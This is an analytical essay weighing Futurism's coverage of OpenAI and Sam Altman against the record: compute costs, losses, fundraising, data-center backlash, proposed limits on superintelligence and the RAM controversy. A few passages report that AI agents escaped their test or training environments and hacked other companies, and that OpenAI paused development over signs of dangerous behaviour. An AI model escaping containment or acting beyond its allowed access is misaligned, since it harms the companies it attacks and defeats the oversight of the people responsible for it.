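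The February cut, which Tangermann had read as a sign of distress, also didn't last. Within five months, a July presentation put the compute bill at $856 billion, even as OpenAI improved its forecast of how much cash it would burn, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Tangermann's spring article explains the reversal better than his April one does, since a company afraid of falling behind would be expected to buy more compute. The changes still reflect badly on OpenAI's numbers, which look more like ambitions than commitments if they can fall and then rise by hundreds of billions of dollars within a year.

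Tangermann's doubts about advertising were better supported. He advised readers to treat OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion in annual advertising revenue by 2030 "with a massive grain of salt." In August the company said its advertising business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year. To reach the target, that business would have to double about every eight months for more than four years. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, noted that Altman had once called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a "last resort." OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February.

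### Revenue and losses

On a podcast posted at the end of October 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman answered, as Fortune (2025) reported. Fortune (2026) later reported that leaked audited accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, up from $3.7 billion the year before. If Altman meant revenue for the calendar year, he was wrong. He didn't specify, though, and may have meant annualized revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, which is well above actual revenue when a company is growing fast.

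OpenAI's losses are just as easy to misread. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which first reported the accounts, gave a loss of about $38.5 billion, up from $5.09 billion in 2024. Clark (2026) explained in *OpenAI's $38 Billion Loss Raises Bigger Questions About AI Economics* that accounting charges from the company's restructuring had inflated the total. OpenAI burned closer to $8 billion in cash that year, according to a CNBC figure cited by Futurism.

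By November 2026, OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it wanted, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tangermann (2026) relayed in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*. The round valued the company at about $1.25 trillion, below its $1.4 trillion goal and behind Anthropic. Tangermann wrote that the industry had shown little evidence of a path to profitability. His headline's claim that investors "Refuse to Keep Cutting Checks" is too strong, since the round still brought in billions. OpenAI's previous known valuation was $852 billion, so its valuation had risen by almost half in the year he described as a meltdown. A month later, the company was still struggling to close the round, and its target was now $20 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reported that investors were frustrated by its opaque finances.

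A dispute over revenue had added to their frustration. In September OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, after a figure of about $70 billion had circulated. The difference, which Landymore called a plummet, was largely due to how sales were counted. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that the higher figure included sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's figures do. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* that OpenAI then said it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November, annualized revenue was still about $50 billion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, described a memo in which Greg Brockman made revenue the company's guiding measure before a stock-market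 listing planned for 2027.

The skeptics' case is strongest on spending. OpenAI reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, on about $10 billion of revenue. The Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than the roughly $35 billion of revenue its quarterly results suggest for the year. In late 2025, it had projected that its 2026 cash burn would be 57 percent of revenue (Fortune, 2025).

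Events in these months also don't fit neatly with the idea that Altman talks up AGI whenever he needs money. OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof in September, the best advertisement yet for its technology, but investors still held back over cash and accounting. In December, with the funding round unfinished, Altman went on a podcast run by the venture-capital firm a16z. He predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold, which sounds like a sales pitch. But he also went back to describing the singularity as a future event and said governments would need to limit how fast AI may improve itself, which could slow the product he was asking investors to fund.

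## 2026: accepted harms, data centers and home computers

In spring 2026 Tangermann asked whether OpenAI could afford its data centers. From late August he wrote more about the problems they, and AI in general, cause for everyone else. He published four articles between August 31 and November 4, on public hatred of data centers, the harms Altman thinks the world should put up with, and the memory chips in home computers.

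### An unpopular industry

In late August, Altman told Time, "Clearly, people hate data centers — right now, at least," and added that people were "pretty negative on AI." Tangermann focused his August 31 article on these remarks. He described a bipartisan movement against data centers, with protesters fighting $130 billion of investment. The protesters argue that data centers threaten water supplies, raise the cost of living, pollute, and benefit only a few wealthy people.

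The remark did Altman no obvious good, since his company needs many more data centers and he had just agreed that the public can't stand them. That fits poorly with Tangermann's older argument that Altman says whatever is convenient, though admitting something so widely known did him little harm. By adding "right now, at least", Altman also implied that the hostility would pass, without saying when.

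Tangermann added that the subject was personal for Altman, because earlier that year a man had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house, and gunfire struck it days later. But by Tangermann's account, the man accused of the firebombing had repeatedly warned that AI would exterminate humankind, which is a different grievance from water or electricity bills. If Altman was "rattled," as the headline put it, the attacks would explain it at least as well as the backlash against data centers does.

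In late October, Altman told John Collison on Cheeky Pint that one of his big disappointments was that the AI field had not "done a great job of explaining" why the technology's potential downsides were worth it. He imagined a listener who accepts that AI may cure cancer and make things cheaper, but who expects to end up with no job and no control over the future. He describes one common fear fairly, but he treats the problem as mainly one of communication, and a better explanation would not fix material problems such as people's electricity bills.

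### "Some bad things"

A few weeks earlier, on Politico's podcast *Decoded*, Altman had said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of AI "and people having the agency." In *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, Tangermann (2026) accused him of being willing to "throw humanity under the bus."

In Futurism's full headline, the world suffers "for the Glories of AI," which is much grander than "some bad things." Altman was saying what people should tolerate, but the headline makes it sound as if he was condemning them to suffer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, also sharpened the remark by putting "some harm" in quotation marks, although other outlets quoted the phrase as "some bad things happening."

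Altman said he would turn down a guarantee that AI would cause no major hacks, scams or misuse of any kind. He would rather let people use the technology freely, even though some will misuse it, because he expects them to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad.

Few people would reject this in principle, since nobody proposes to abolish email to stop fraud. The disagreement is over how much harm to accept and who suffers it. Altman spoke of "orders of magnitude" but gave no figures for the benefits or the harms in the remarks Tangermann quoted. Adding up the benefits also hides who gets them, since cheaper legal advice for one person does nothing for another who has lost their savings to a scam.

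Tangermann objected that Altman was in effect asking people to "give the AI industry a pass" while its models broke into foreign governments and agencies. He noted that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. A week before the article, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing development of its most advanced models because the newest had shown too many signs of dangerous behavior.

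These incidents are serious, but they involve AI systems acting on their own, while the trade Altman described was mostly about people misusing AI. According to *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026), he refused to accept catastrophic risks or loss of control. That would rule out escaped agents if an escape counts as loss of control, but his distinction is least clear for the kind of accident his own company has had. When an agent breaks out, hacks a company and is then shut down, Altman could call it a major hack, which he would tolerate, or a loss of control, which he would not.

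### Lighter rules and firmer limits

Altman also told Politico that OpenAI favored a "lighter-touch regulatory stance." Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026) quotes Altman telling the interviewer, senior technology reporter Brendan Bordelon, "I think there's a lot of daylight." Stanciuc reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed on regulation.

A month earlier he had sounded much more worried. At a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina, he said the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody," according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). "Take our word for it," he said of the far more capable models on the way. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof six days later, which supported his claim in that case. Later in September he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. He also backed a call that month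 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

On November 30, Altman went further and, in a joint post with Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles behind the proposal. Companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control.

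One person can consistently hold all three positions: alarm in September, a light touch in October and limits in November. Governments license nuclear power stations far more strictly than cars, although cars kill many more people, because a reactor accident can do damage on a scale that no car crash can. Altman made a similar distinction when he accepted ordinary misuse but rejected loss of control. His November post matches the stricter half of what he told Politico.

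Constantin noted that the plan in the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ." Perplexity can be used to rank models, but it doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people at science, persuasion or hacking, the abilities the limits are supposed to restrict.

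Shared limits would suit OpenAI in one respect, because they would bind its competitors too. Altman and Brockman made this argument themselves, writing that cautious companies would fall behind without common rules. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. The company says this pause came "at a real competitive cost." Only OpenAI has made that claim, and the escape had left it with an awkward choice, but the pause is still better evidence of sincerity than a published post.

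Altman seems to know how this looks. When Collison brought up a *Saturday Night Live* joke on Cheeky Pint about AI companies that urge the public to urge them to stop, Altman said it was funny "because it was so true."

### What Altman said about memory

The dispute over memory came from the same conversation. Running an AI model on one's own computer, known as local inference, takes a lot of DRAM, the working memory most people call RAM, because the model has to stay in memory while it runs. Data centers need DRAM too, but there a single copy of a model can serve many people at once.

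By October 2026 memory was scarce and expensive. Tangermann opened his October 30 article by reporting that Intel's shares had just fallen almost 30 percent, which analysts thought might be due to a slump in the PC market. He blamed the AI boom for making memory and storage "practically unaffordable." Contrary Research also includes an OpenAI memory deal in its account of the shortage, so Altman was talking about a shortage that his own company had contributed to.

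Altman raised the subject about 29 minutes in, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM*. He said many people assume that open-source models running at home will make data centers unnecessary. *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes his next remarks at greater length than Tangermann did. Altman said it was "quite terrible," from a "global allocation perspective," for everybody to have some of "the world's limited supply of DRAM" in their own computers "being used 5% of the time." He wanted "maximum utilization in the cloud" to cope with "this very supply-constrained environment."

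His point depended on memory being scarce, because if it were plentiful, an idle chip in someone's bedroom would deprive nobody. He mentioned the limited supply twice in three sentences, the second time as a condition of the argument.

Under that condition, the argument is reasonable but incomplete. Memory that one person uses 5 percent of the time could serve 20 people if they took turns, but many of them would want it at the same hours, and a home computer needs memory for other tasks too. People also have reasons other than efficiency to run a model at home, such as keeping their documents private or avoiding a subscription.

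In the passage of the interview that outlets quoted, Altman treats the memory supply as fixed and discusses only who should have it. He is not known to have called for more memory production during the interview.

### From the remark to the headline

Tangermann ended his quotation of the key sentence at "computer," cutting the clause about memory being used 5 percent of the time. The cut makes Altman appear to complain that people have the chips, when he was complaining that the chips sit idle. Tangermann also wrote that Altman had blamed the shortage on "selfish individuals" who wanted to run AI at home. In the quoted remarks, Altman doesn't call anyone selfish or say what caused the shortage.

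Tangermann kept Altman's words "limited supply" and, in a slightly different transcription, "very constrained environment." A careful reader of his article could see that Altman was talking about a shortage, despite the headline about owning computers.

Other outlets stretched the remark too. Tom's Hardware wrote that Altman had called it quite terrible to run inference locally "and, by extension," to have DRAM at home. Moon (2026), in *Sam Altman is upset at you for hoarding RAM*, at least kept the point about low use in her summary. Holwerda filed his post under "Technofascism" and announced that he was putting a 32-bit operating system on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. Such a system can normally use only about four gigabytes, so he would be deliberately wasting the rest.

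Altman's wording was easy to misread. He said "everybody," and his description of memory sitting idle most of the day fits an ordinary family computer as well as one bought to run AI. Someone who had just paid far more than usual for a memory upgrade could reasonably take the remark personally.

### An apparent reversal

On November 3, the night of the midterm elections, Altman responded on X that he wanted memory to be plentiful everywhere, with no limit on how much anyone put in a home computer. He also wrote that he was annoyed that his remark "was taken out of context." He told another user, "I want you to have so much [RAM]," and "Let's build more." GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should be able to buy* reports that he said people should "be able to buy a lot of RAM for their own computer."

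In 2023, Tangermann accused Altman of changing his tune. He did so again on November 4, writing that Altman was "suddenly singing a different tune" and trying to save face "by arguing he didn't say what he said." TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments* took a similar view and called Altman's solution to the shortage, more production, unconvincing. New memory factories take years to build, so more production would do little for anyone buying a computer in 2026.

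| Date | Source | Wording | Compared with the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 29 | Altman on Cheeky Pint | Home memory "used 5% of the time" is a "quite terrible" allocation | Assumes a shortage |
| Oct. 30 | Tangermann's headline | People "Shouldn't Own Computers" | Altman did not say this |
| Oct. 30 | Tom's Hardware's headline | "Quite terrible" for a PC to have RAM | No mention of shortage or idle memory |
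| Oct. 31 | Moon's headline | Altman is "upset at you for hoarding RAM" | "Upset" and "hoarding" are additions |
| Nov. 3–4 | Altman on X | Wants people to have as much memory as they like | New emphasis on production; no retraction |
| Nov. 4 | Tangermann's headline | Altman "Reverses Position" | Treats the October headline as his position |

"Reverses" is too strong. During a bread shortage, a person can say without contradiction that nobody should keep loaves they won't eat and that bakers should bake more. Altman never said that people shouldn't own memory, or that he had been wrong about idle memory. Much of the difference between his two positions comes from the October headlines.

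Altman's defense of himself is also too generous. The headlines left out the shortage, but the shortage was real, so he meant his criticism to apply to existing conditions. The full passage still shows that he thinks most people's memory would do more good in a data center. On X he said people should have as much as they want, but he did not say whether he meant now or only once there is enough for everyone. If he meant now, he changed his position.

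He also wrote that he had long been "arguing for the world to ramp up memory production." His 2024 search for investors to expand the world's supply of chips gives this some support, although reports at the time described chips in general. The defense would have been more convincing if he had raised it alongside his complaint about home computers.

### The suggested motives

Tangermann suggested a commercial motive for the original remark, since people who can run AI at home have less reason to pay for cloud AI subscriptions. OpenAI does have this interest, because it sells access to models in data centers and competes with PC buyers for memory. Tangermann also reported that free models from China had made local inference popular. The interest is a reason to check the argument about idle chips, but it does not refute that argument, which an engineer with no stake in OpenAI could also make.

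Altman's commercial interest was the same on November 3 as on October 29, so it cannot explain a reversal. Sending memory to the cloud benefits OpenAI, and so would making more of it. More production would lower DRAM prices for everybody, and OpenAI is one of the buyers that would gain most.

Tangermann attributed the change in tone to politics. He wrote that Altman spoke up "now that Big Tech" had suffered a "bruising defeat" after years of courting the Trump administration, and Futurism's summary states that Altman "changed his mind after the election." The only evidence for this is the timing, which is weaker evidence than it looks. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID number. According to the IDs in Tangermann's links, Altman told the user "Let's build more" at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, more than two hours before the polls closed in California. He posted the longer complaint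 about context shortly after midnight.

The simpler explanation is that Altman was reacting to ridicule. By then people had been mocking him for four days, and that morning Moore (2026) reported in *The people deserve to have their RAM too!* that Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI and rarely misses a chance to embarrass Altman, had joined in. Altman could also have been reacting to early results or expecting bad ones, but if he had been worried about voters, he would have done better to correct the record before they voted.

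Altman's statements in October, before any backlash over memory, support a better charge of inconsistency. He told Politico that the world should put up with scams and hacks partly for the sake of "people having the agency." Few uses of AI give a person more agency than running a model on their own machine, where no company can read the conversation, raise the price or withdraw the service. Yet later that month, in the passage that outlets quoted, he discussed running a model at home purely as a matter of allocation and gave agency no weight.
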